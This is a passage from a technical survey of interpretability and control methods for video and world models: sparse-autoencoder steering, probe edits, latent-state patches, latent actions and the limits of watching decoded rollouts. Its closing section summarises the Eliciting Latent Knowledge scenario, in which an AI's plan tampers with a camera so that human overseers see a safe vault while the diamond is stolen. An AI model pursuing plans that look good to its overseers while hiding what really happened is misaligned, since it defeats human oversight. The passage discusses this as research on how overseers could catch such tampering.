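Suppose the dictionary has three entries, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation vector is $(3,4)$. Three units of the first entry plus four of the second reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. Five units of the third entry also reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours using the third entry alone. The lower penalty doesn't show whether that entry corresponds to something a person would recognise, which researchers usually investigate by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

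A dictionary can also be used for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a common method. They set one number in $z$ to a chosen value, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, so that whatever the dictionary failed to capture passes through unchanged.

### Dictionaries that flicker

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained dictionaries on two frozen encoders, DINOv2 and VideoMAE. DINOv2 is an image model, so they applied it to 16 frames of each clip. That gave 4,096 patches per clip, each with 768 numbers. Their dictionaries had 6,144 entries, of which 64 could be active for each patch.

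A standard autoencoder encodes each patch separately, with no information about which patches come from neighbouring frames. Only the 64 highest-ranked entries stay active, so a tiny change in the picture can switch an entry off by moving it from 64th to 65th place. An entry for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. On DINOv2, the correlation of activations from one frame to the next was 0.435 before encoding and 0.277 afterwards. Smoothing the encoded activations raised the correlation only to 0.280 at best, and cut an action-recognition probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 7.1%.

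Dokme and Vishwanath therefore added a term to the training loss. For the patch at position $p$ in frame $t$, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,p})/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,j})/\kappa\big)},$$

where $s$ measures how similar two lists of entries are, $j$ runs over the patches used for comparison and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The term is small when a patch's entries resemble those at the same position in the next frame more than those of other patches. In some versions they also required the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

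| Dictionary on DINOv2 | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Frame-to-frame correlation | Action accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original activations) | – | 0.435 | 17.4 |
| Standard | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1 |
| With temporal term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2 |
| With temporal term and grouped entries | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4 |
| Same, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0 |

Steadier entries came at the price of poorer reconstruction, and even the standard dictionary missed more than half of the variation in individual patches.

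The entries mostly describe appearance. One responded to flat surfaces across many different actions. Another was active in clips of someone pushing an object off a table, mainly on the hand. Although this entry is related to an action, it can't directly represent the hand's motion, because DINOv2 processes each frame as a still image. VideoMAE's entries could represent motion because the model combines information across frames, but none of the study's seven measures tests for speed or direction. The temporal term also rewards stability at a fixed position. An entry that follows a moving ball changes at every patch the ball crosses, so training with this term may favour the background over the moving object.

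A good action score isn't evidence that a dictionary's individual entries are meaningful. With the decoder frozen at random values and only the encoder trained, action accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained dictionary. Training the decoder did improve reconstruction, measured on activations averaged over each clip, from 0.578 to 0.910. Scores for how consistently an entry responds to one kind of clip also depend on which model's activations are used to judge whether clips are similar. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.36 using their own activations, but both scored about 0.68 using CLIP's.

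In the study's ablation, removing the ten entries that the action probe weighted most lowered its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random entries did no harm. The researchers removed the entries from the probe's input and left the video encoder untouched, so the result shows only what the probe uses. Removing the top 100 entries lowered accuracy less, to 16.1%. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such reversals to interactions between positive and negative weights in the probe, so it is risky to conclude that those ten entries contain the information about actions.

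### Dictionaries inside generators

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to stop CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo from generating nudity or particular celebrities. The autoencoder combines neighbouring patches within each frame using convolutions. One part of its dictionary represents the general scene, and the other has separate groups of entries for the concepts to be removed. During training, the generator's cross-attention maps indicate where each concept appears. The researchers then select entries that respond more strongly to the target than to the background or any other concept.

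These entries describe appearance. A training term discourages the scene entries from changing between frames, but nothing in the method represents how an object moves. The method is meant to locate a body or face in each frame and at each denoising step.

The researchers compared three ways of using the selected entries on HunyuanVideo. Structural similarity measures how much of the unedited video survives, and higher is better.

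| Edit | Nudity rate (%) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13 | – |
| Subtract the selected entries | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| Set all activations in the marked area to zero | 6.56 | 53.51 |
| Guide denoising towards a safe prompt in the marked area | 7.13 | 65.69 |

Subtracting the dictionary entries tests most directly whether they control the concept, and it left most of the nudity in place. Zeroing the whole area removed nearly all of it but also damaged the scene, as one would expect when an ablation overwrites everything there. The best result came from using the dictionary to find the area and a text prompt to change what appeared in it. *EraseSAE* is therefore good evidence that a dictionary can locate a concept in a video generator, but weaker evidence that its entries can control the concept effectively.

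In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of control, though only for still images. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators that use diffusion transformers, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how they prepared the activations. For each dictionary entry, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly, each from a different image, and averaged their representations in a model that matches images with text. A user can then type "red dress" and retrieve the entry whose patches match best. Subtracting the representation of "dress" before searching helps find an entry for red rather than one for dresses.

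They steered by adding the entry's direction to the activations of patches inside the chosen area at every denoising step. They compared this with a stronger reference, the difference between the activations for the original image and for one generated from a prompt that already included the change. With the best dictionary for each of three generators, a single entry achieved 78% to 86% of the reference's improvement in how well the area matched the request. This somewhat overstates how well steering works, because they chose the most successful steering strength for each case after measuring the result. A better match inside the area didn't consistently come with less change outside it. The benchmark covers changes to colour, material, texture, and the local appearance and shape of objects, but no changes over time.

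*D-Scope* also shows why reconstruction is a poor measure of a dictionary's usefulness. One dictionary explained 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but only 1.5% of its entries were active on the last 256,000 patches before the researchers saved it. In a sample of its entries, only 0.5% were active in enough images to be searchable.

### Are dictionaries worth using?

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can end up with different entries because training starts from random numbers. Dokme and Vishwanath report little variation across three random starts, but they compare overall performance, which could be the same for two different sets of entries. Jørgensen and Hansen also acknowledge that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to list all of a network's concepts. These limits matter less to someone who needs only one entry that turns a dress red. The 15 dictionaries that Xu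 and colleagues tested on each generator achieved 69% to 82% of the reference's improvement on average. But someone who searches a dictionary for a danger can't conclude from a missing entry that the network lacks the concept.

Simpler methods may also work better. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways to make a language model include a chosen concept in its answers. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them gets zero overall. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model did best.

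Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the choice of dictionary entries was part of the problem. They matched entries to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept those that measurably affected the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with the dictionaries then worked nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but still not as well as prompting. The improvement depended on labelled data, which reduces the advantage of a method meant to find concepts without labels.

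Prompting isn't always available or effective for video models. V-JEPA 2 has no text prompt, and on HunyuanVideo, a prompt listing what to avoid reduced the nudity rate only to 57.25%, compared with 7.13% for *EraseSAE*. For a model without prompts, sparse dictionaries are better compared with a direction computed from examples with and without the desired change. In *D-Scope*, such a direction beat the average result from single dictionary entries, although it required activations from an image that already had the change.

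### One toolkit for many models

Researchers often rewrite these tools for each new world model, because much of the existing software is designed for language models without actions or rollouts. Challagundla and colleagues built WorldModelLens to avoid this. A model only has to provide four functions: encode an observation, apply the transition, create an initial state and sample a latent state. Decoders, reward predictors and other parts are optional. The same code can then probe activations, ablate them, train sparse autoencoders or replay a rollout with an edited state.

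The paper lists adapters for nine models, including PlaNet, three versions of Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and IRIS. Some are re-implementations that don't load the original trained weights. The researchers demonstrated the analyses only on I-JEPA, a joint-embedding model for still images that takes no actions. They ranked image patches by how much attention each received in the model's predictor, and by how much each affected the prediction according to a gradient-based measure. The two rankings were statistically unrelated in three of the four layers and agreed only modestly in the other.

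In provisional timings, the toolkit made each step of I-JEPA about 12% slower when attached but inactive, and almost seven times slower when it recorded every activation. Light monitoring may therefore be practical to run continuously, but full recording is better suited to later analysis. Studies of full-scale Dreamer, V-JEPA and NVIDIA's Cosmos video models are still in progress.

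## Can editing the internal state change the predicted future as intended?

Suppose an engineer wants a world model to predict what would happen if the ball behind the screen were rolling faster. She could edit the model's activations and let it continue. She could then judge the edit by three increasingly strict standards: whether it changes what a probe reads from the activations, whether it changes the model's next prediction, and whether it produces a whole rollout in which the ball has the new speed and everything the speed doesn't affect stays the same. Only one of the experiments below meets the strictest standard, and its model was not trained on video.

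### Changing a probe's reading

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable". The experiment used the base version of VideoMAE, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per patch. Alam trained a linear probe on IntPhys clips to estimate the probability that a clip is impossible, took the probe's weights $w$ as a direction, and added that direction to every patch at layer 5:

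$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

On 72 test clips, the average estimate was 0.595 before the edit. It rose to 1.0 with $\alpha = 5$ and fell to about 0 with $\alpha = -5$.

The same probe supplied the direction and scored the result, which makes this outcome a matter of arithmetic. The probe computes $w \cdot f + b$ from the averaged activations $f$ and converts the total into a probability. Adding $\alpha v$ to every patch adds $\alpha v$ to the average, so the total becomes

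$$w \cdot (f + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot f + b) + \alpha \|w\|.$$

The increase is the same for every clip, so a large enough $\alpha$ drives the output of any probe of this kind to 0 or 1, even if the probe was trained on random labels. The edit also made the probe classify every clip the same way. Before the edit, it classified about 75% of the clips as impossible, although only half of them were. Steering toward "impossible" changed the classification of the remaining 25%, and steering toward "possible" changed that of the 75%.

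Alam also inserted the layer-5 direction at each of the other layers. Edits at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's verdict on 25% of the clips, and edits at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam takes this as evidence that the effect is localised in and before the physics emergence zone. But the probe read layer 5, and a network computes its layers in order, so edits at later layers could not have affected the reading, and the cutoff would have appeared after whichever layer the probe read.

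The probe's scores don't show anything emerging at layer 5 either, since accuracy was 70.1% there and 69.8% at layer 0. Alam defines the zone as all layers within five percentage points of the best. That definition also covers layers 2 and 3, as well as layer 11, which is near the output and scored 66.0%, but Alam counts only layers 0, 1 and 5.

Even the 70% may be too high. When a probe scored below 50% on validation clips, Alam reversed its sign and reported 100% minus its accuracy. Scores below chance would be expected if matched IntPhys clips were split between training and validation. As the section on diffusion models explained, if a network encodes the beginning and end of a clip separately, the two possible clips in a matched set have the same total score as the two impossible ones. If the probe has learned to give −1 to both possible clips and +1 to one impossible clip, the other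 impossible clip must score −3, so the probe confidently classifies it as possible. Reversing the sign counts this mistake as correct. This is only a possible explanation, because Alam attributes the reversed directions to the small training set and doesn't report whether matched clips were kept together. It would also account for the surprisingly good score at the first layer.

The paper also trained a separate probe for each IntPhys principle and found that the directions for "continuity" and "solidity" were 86.1° apart. IntPhys doesn't test solidity, so the angle isn't evidence about solidity. It also isn't strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

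The experiment would be more informative if it edited layer 5 and then read a later layer with a probe trained on other clips. An even better test would pass the edited activations to VideoMAE's decoder and check whether it fills in the hidden patches differently. Alam lists decoding as future work.

### Two or three dimensions, or twenty?

The accuracy of Alam's probe fell to near chance after two or three rounds of removing the direction it used and retraining it. The paper concludes that two or three directions dominate the representation of plausibility, which helps explain why a single vector is enough to steer it. Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 rounds to get the same result for plausibility, and far more for the direction of motion, which they could not steer along a single axis.

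The single vector's success follows from the arithmetic above, not from the low count. The low count may also describe the model poorly. A probe that starts at 70% has only 20 percentage points to lose before it reaches chance, whereas the probes of Joseph and colleagues started between 85% and 95%. With 216 training clips and 768 numbers per clip, a weak signal that survives the first removals could easily go unnoticed.

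Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since by Alam's account both studies took their labelled clips from the same development set. The models differ more, as Joseph and colleagues studied much larger encoders. They also report that the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models have no reliable emergence zone. VideoMAE-base may encode less about plausibility, leaving less to remove. Running one procedure on both models with the same clips would separate these causes. Until someone does, the count of two or three is weak evidence that plausibility is compact in video encoders generally.

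### Changing the next prediction

Zhang examined the model's own output after an edit, using IRIS and DIAMOND, the Atari world models from the previous section. IRIS compresses each frame into a 4 by 4 grid of discrete tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next frame's tokens.

To find directions to edit, Zhang first trained probes on 10,000 frames from each game, using the Atari's memory as the source of the true positions. The best layer of each model gave these results for Breakout:

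| Quantity | Raw pixels ($R^2$) | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so only the ball results are evidence that the models have computed something. In IRIS, most of that computation happens before the transformer. A probe on the component that turns frames into tokens already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the ball is easiest to read at the narrowest point of the network. For both models, linear probes read the ball better in Pong, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Pong has no bricks and fewer objects.

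Zhang then pushed the activations at layer 5 of IRIS along a probe's direction and measured the change in the predicted token distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The size of the change correlated with the strength of the push at 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. In the paper's abstract, Zhang takes this as evidence that the representations are "functionally used rather than merely correlated".

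This is a better test than Alam's because the change has to pass through five more layers and reach the prediction. But the divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, not how it changed. It could have been just as large if a push to the right had made the ball vanish. It would probably also grow with the strength of a push in almost any direction that affects the later layers. Zhang compares the probes with several controls, including an untrained model, but reports no edits in random directions.

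The changes were also small. At the strongest push reported, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Turning a 50–50 choice into a 53–47 one gives a divergence of about 0.002. By comparison, replacing the single token that covers part of the score and the bricks gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

Zhang suggests that the paddle's larger effect means IRIS relies more on it. The difference could also arise because shifts of equal size along the two directions may not move the paddle and the ball equal distances on the screen, and the experiment didn't convert shift size into screen distance. Zhang edited only IRIS, only on Breakout, and acknowledges that shifting activations along one direction is a coarse intervention.

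Editing a video generator's internal values can likewise improve its output without giving control over events. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied rare, very large values that occur in a few fixed dimensions of these networks. The values are largest in the patches of the first frame and rise again at the borders of later ones. Adjusting them early in denoising improved picture quality and coherence over time in several text-to-video models, but the method doesn't let a user choose a specific change in events, such as making a ball move faster.

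### One patch and twelve steps

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested edits much more strictly. They changed a model's state once, gave it no further input, and compared its next 12 predicted steps with a simulator's. The model is a small recurrent network whose state has 192 numbers. Its world contains two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena.

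They built the edit, or patch, in four stages:

1. They ran the model on a recorded motion up to step 7 and stored its state, $z^F$. They ran it again with the same history, except that the observation at step 7 gave one disc a different horizontal or vertical velocity. The second state minus the first shows how the model itself registers such a change.
2. They collected 1,024 of these differences and used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors. They kept the four strongest axes as the columns of a matrix $U_4$.
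3. They fitted a linear formula, with a constant term, that takes the current positions and velocities of both discs and the requested change in velocity. Its output is $c$, the four amounts to add along the four axes.
4. To test a new request, they calculated $c$ and applied the patch once:

$$z^* = z^F + U_4 c.$$

Without the third stage, an engineer would have to know the model's correct edited state in advance. With the formula, she could specify a change in physical terms, but she would still need the true positions and velocities, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera.

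A rollout passed if it met all five criteria. The edited velocity had to be correct at the start, as did quantities that follow directly from it, such as the discs' relative velocity. The other coordinates had to stay unchanged. The next 12 states had to match the simulated future, and the motion had to obey the simulator's rules, so discs could not overlap or leave the arena. At least 80% of rollouts had to pass in each of two groups, motions without collisions and motions with an upcoming collision.

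The researchers tried patches with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more axes on three trained models. They decided in advance that a patch size would count as successful if it passed on at least two of the models, and four axes was the smallest size that did. They then froze the procedure, trained three new models from different random starts, and again required two of the three to pass. Each new model needed its own axes.

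| New model | Passed, no collision (%) | Passed, with a collision (%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 91.4 | Pass |
| 2 | 100.0 | 92.2 | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1 | 97.3 | Fail |

The result met the rule, although one of the three models fell short of the required 80%. Several controls support it. A random patch of the same length failed on all three new models, and patches meant for the other disc or another time step did not reproduce the effect. Axes and formula fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again on two of three models. The same patch formula, fitted only to changes in one velocity component, could change both components of a disc at once. The median pass rate for these combined edits was 90.1%, compared with 97.0% when the model received the edited observation directly.

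Liu and Chen caution that four is not the dimension of the model's state. The number may mainly reflect the questions they asked, because two discs with two velocity components each can change in exactly four ways. If each change moved the state in a fixed direction, four axes would be enough to describe every response, but one or two would not.

The tolerances are generous as well. In motions without collisions, the edited velocity could be off by roughly 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the component, and the requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264. An edit that left the velocity unchanged could therefore meet this criterion for the two smaller changes, but not the largest. Random patches failed, so disturbing the state isn't enough to pass, but separate pass rates for each size of change would show more clearly how much the patch achieves.

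This may also explain why the same approach failed for positions. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The intended patch passed the basic rollout test on all three development models, but so did a random patch and no patch at all. The intended patch also failed the test of affecting only the right disc. Without the controls, Liu and Chen would have counted a patch with no demonstrable effect as a success. If the velocity tolerances were applied to positions, they would allow an error of more than 0.20, so even the largest shift would be too small to detect. Liu and Chen say the failure doesn't show that position information is missing or that no position edit could work.

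After a successful edit, the change quickly spread beyond the four axes. In a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, only about 1.6% of a patch's effect (by squared size) remained along those axes after one step in the main family of models. The rest had spread through the other 188 dimensions. So editing four numbers is enough to change the predicted future, but someone who monitored only those four would lose track of the edit almost at once.

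### How far the result carries over to video

At each visible moment, Liu and Chen's model received both discs' positions and velocities as numbers, with slight noise. A video model would have to infer these from pixels. Their architecture also reserves separate parts of the state for each disc, which probably makes it easier to edit one disc's state without changing the other's. A V-JEPA encoder has no such division.

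The training data also helped. Half of the sequences contained a sudden change in velocity like those the patches were meant to produce, so the model had been trained to continue from altered states. Liu and Chen also trained models only on unaltered motion. These models could often predict the right future when an observation showed a changed velocity, but Liu and Chen did not build patches for them. It is therefore unknown whether the method works on a network trained only on passive observation, as most video models are.

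Natural video contains few pairs of clips that share a history and differ only in one object's velocity. Simulated video could supply them, but an edit learned from rendered balls might not transfer to camera recordings. A test on V-JEPA 2 would also need a way to measure an object's speed in the forecast, because the model predicts representations rather than pixels.

One result suggests that training data could affect how well such edits work. Joseph and colleagues contrast their video encoders with Walrus (2025), a transformer trained on simulations of physical equations, including those for fluids. Other researchers could steer Walrus with low-dimensional edits. The comparison is loose, since changing a phenomenon in a simulated fluid is a different task from setting a ball's direction to an exact angle. Still, models may be more likely to learn compact variables from data generated directly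 from equations than from footage in which physics is mixed with lighting, texture and camera movement.

### Control from outside

An engineer who can't find the right internal edit can use the inputs the model already accepts. A text prompt is the simplest, but "the ball rolls faster" doesn't specify how much faster, from what moment, or what else must stay the same. Actions are more exact. For example, a model trained on robot commands can take a gripper movement in centimetres. But actions cover only what the robot can do, so they can't make a ball heavier or remove friction from the floor.

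A model can accept an action as input without representing what the action changes. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose corridors look alike. Turning left and turning right lead to almost identical images, so a model can predict both images well while giving the two futures nearly the same latent state.

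Zhou and Zhang rolled out pairs of action sequences from the same history and compared the distances between the predicted latent states. Their score is the probability that a pair with different outcomes lies further apart than a pair with the same outcome, so chance is 0.5. Five common designs scored between 0.58 and 0.70 in the maze and between 0.61 and 0.71 on a task of pushing a partly hidden object. Zhou and Zhang then added a training term that separates futures with different outcomes, especially those that look similar. The scores rose to 0.86 in the maze and 0.84 on the pushing task, where the success rate was 74.6%, compared with 65.1% for the best of the five designs. The term requires outcome labels, which they took from the simulator's hidden state.

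### Learned actions

Most online video comes without any record of actions. Latent-action models try to infer them. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, describe the usual method. One network, $g$, compares the states before and after a step and produces a latent action. A second, $p$, has to predict the next state from the past and that latent action:

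$$z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \text{minimise } \|s_{t+1} - p(s_{0:t}, z_t)\|_1.$$

Here $s_t$ is the representation of a frame and $z_t$ is the latent action. The first network receives the next frame as input, so it could copy the entire frame into $z_t$ and leave the second network with nothing to learn. Developers prevent this by limiting how much information $z_t$ can hold.

Genie, a 2024 model trained on video games, limits $z_t$ to a small set of discrete codes, which suits a game with a few buttons. Several later systems do the same. Garrido and colleagues trained on varied online videos, where a step could be a dancer turning or a car entering the frame. On these videos, discrete codes were hardly better than no action input. Lists of 128 continuous numbers worked better when the researchers kept most of the numbers near zero or added noise to them. In one clip, these versions captured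 a man walking into the scene, which the discrete version could not do properly.

To control such a model, someone has to choose $z_t$ without knowing the next frame. Garrido and colleagues took the latent action for a person entering one video and applied it to another video, and the model predicted a person entering there too. They also trained a small network to translate known robot or navigation commands into latent actions. With this network, their model planned about as well as models trained with action labels, although it had learned its dynamics only from unlabelled natural video. These methods give practical control over the model while its internal variables remain unidentified.

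The meaning of a latent action is less certain. The people, animals and machines in online video have different kinds of bodies, so the actions that Garrido and colleagues' model learned mostly describe changes at a place in the picture, relative to the camera. The same latent action could then move a hand in one scene and a cup in another. *Olaf-World* (2026) addresses the related problem that most methods learn from isolated clips, and nothing in their training makes a latent action mean the same thing in different environments. It matches latent actions to the overall effect that a sequence has on the scene.

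A latent action can also encode changes that no agent caused. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified model in which all the networks are linear. When the background changes unpredictably, the latent action is the predicting network's only source of information about the change. Training rewards accurate prediction of the whole frame, so under the paper's conditions every optimal solution encodes some of the background in the latent action.

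In a test of LAPA, a latent-action model, the latent action carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement. The test used robot recordings in which software had replaced the robot with a different one making the same movement. LAPA received the current frame with robot A and inferred a latent action from a next frame with robot B. If the latent action had held only the movement, the prediction should have shown robot A, but it looked like robot B. Compared with the correct image of robot A, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than normal, which means over five times the squared error. Compared with the image of robot B, it was only 1.9 decibels worse than LAPA's normal result for that robot.

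How much background leaks into the latent action depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the representation responds to those changes. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend encoders that are less sensitive to the background. They also show why a few true action labels help. Training the latent action to stay the same when only the surroundings differ helps too. Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 representations instead of pixels, partly to reduce this leakage.

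External control can therefore be useful before anyone understands the internal state, but it doesn't show how the model carries out a request or what else changes. Liu and Chen's checks would be just as useful here. A tester could change one command in a simulated scene, keep the history fixed, and measure whether objects the command should not affect still match the simulator. Applying the same latent action to a different robot or background would show whether it transfers only the movement.

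## What can a person learn by watching the predicted video?

The most obvious way to check a world model is to decode its rollout into frames and look at them. Before a robot tilts a bottle over a plate, someone could watch the predicted video and stop the robot if rice ends up on the plate. This works only if the frames show what matters and their content comes from the model's state rather than from patterns the decoder learned in training.

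### What a decoder leaves out and makes up

If a decoder turns two latent states into the same frame, a viewer can't tell them apart, even if their consequences are very different. A full opaque bottle, for example, looks the same as an empty one. An ordinary camera image doesn't show temperature directly, or how hard a gripper is squeezing. Small objects can also disappear from the predicted video because they contribute little to pixel error.

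In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two robot tasks around this problem. In one, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one Dreamer model on colour video and another on both colour and infrared video. Each model had a safety filter, a learned controller that takes over when it predicts danger. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate 85% of the time.

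In a recording where the arm lifts the pan, both models predicted the visible changes, but the colour-only model wrongly classified the outcome as overheating. A person watching its rollouts might not have noticed the error. The usual accuracy figure could also have misled a developer. A linear probe on the encoded colour images detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe moments equally, was only 62.6%. With infrared images, this balanced accuracy was 98.3%.

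In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The colour-only model could recognise a spill once the rice was visible, but it predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

One remedy is to make the model predict more than the camera shows. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour video but was trained to predict infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures. The model apparently learned the effect of lifting the pan from the extra training, but not how hot the wax was. A viewer could therefore learn something from its predicted infrared images but shouldn't rely on them for the wax's temperature.

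A decoder also has to give every pixel a colour, whether or not the state contains that information. Suppose the state records that there is a mug on the table but not its colour, and half the mugs in training were red, $(1,0,0)$, and half blue, $(0,0,1)$. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, a purple that no training mug had. The odd colour is at least a sign that information is missing. A generative decoder, such as a diffusion model, produces a convincing red or blue mug. To discover that the state doesn't determine the colour, the viewer would have to decode the same state several times and see the colour change.

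V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, so anyone who wants to view its forecasts has to train one afterwards on real frames and the encoder's representations of them. Where the encoder has discarded detail, this decoder fills it in from regularities in its own training images. The predictor's forecasts may also differ from the representation of any real frame. The decoder was not trained on such inputs, and it may turn a faulty forecast into a familiar-looking scene. As with a powerful probe, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from V-JEPA 2 and how much from the decoder.

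### Realistic frames, wrong physics

Large video generators do come with decoders, and their frames can look almost perfect. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generators that produce realistic-looking video also get the physics right. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The researchers filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of them, and must produce the remaining five. Most also receive a text description.

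Three of the four measures compare where motion occurs. If $R$ is the set of pixels that change in the real video and $G$ the set that change in the generated one, the basic measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}.$$

If each set has 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. One measure uses all the places where anything moved during the clip, another compares the videos frame by frame to test the timing, and a third takes the amount of motion into account. The fourth is the squared difference between pixels. Two real recordings of the same experiment don't match exactly, so the final score is scaled so that a second real recording would get 100.

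A version of Google's VideoPoet that takes several frames as input scored highest of the eight models tested, at 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real by the study's measure. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to tell a generated clip from a real one, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 77.3% for that version of VideoPoet. In a scenario where someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 produced frames that each looked realistic but formed an impossible sequence, in which a candle appeared and the match lit it.

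The results from Motamed and colleagues support the safer conclusion that realistic frames don't guarantee correct physics. Their own conclusion, that physical understanding is unrelated to visual realism, goes further than their data. The correlation wasn't statistically significant, but with only eight models it would have had to reach about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots when the instructions called for a fixed camera, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics.

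Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test clips had unclear or wrong text descriptions, and that 59 contained movement unrelated to the physical effect being tested. They corrected the descriptions, adapted them to each generator, removed the unrelated movement and scored each clip separately, which changed the ranking of six newer models.

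| Model | Original evaluation | Verified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera motion. Its score also fell from 42.8 in a single run on the original evaluation in October 2025 to an average of 12.7 by April 2026 with the same prompts. Whatever the cause, a score for a model that runs on a company's servers may not describe the version people use a few months later.

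All these scores are far below 100, but poor physics is only one possible reason. A generator also loses points if it produces a different outcome that is physically possible. For example, if it receives only one frame of a rolling ball, it may have to guess the ball's speed. Rädsch and colleagues also note that Physics-IQ doesn't check whether quantities such as energy and momentum are conserved.

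*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu et al., 2026) tests text-to-video models on a range of physical phenomena, and includes prompts for deliberately impossible events. A generator that follows such prompts well can show a ball falling upwards. This is useful for making films, but it means the generator's video of an event isn't evidence that the event could happen.

Physics-IQ can detect errors because it compares the predicted video with a recording of what happened. Someone watching a robot's predicted video before the robot acts has no such recording. They would notice a candle appearing from nowhere, but a ball that rolls ten centimetres too far looks as natural as one that stops in the right place.

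### The missing diamond

A predicted video can mislead people even when it is perfectly accurate. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecasts, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts look good to them.

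Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it on its pedestal. The predicted video would look fine, and it would be correct, because the camera would show a diamond.

To forecast the footage after the tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally. The problem of getting a model to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat those too.

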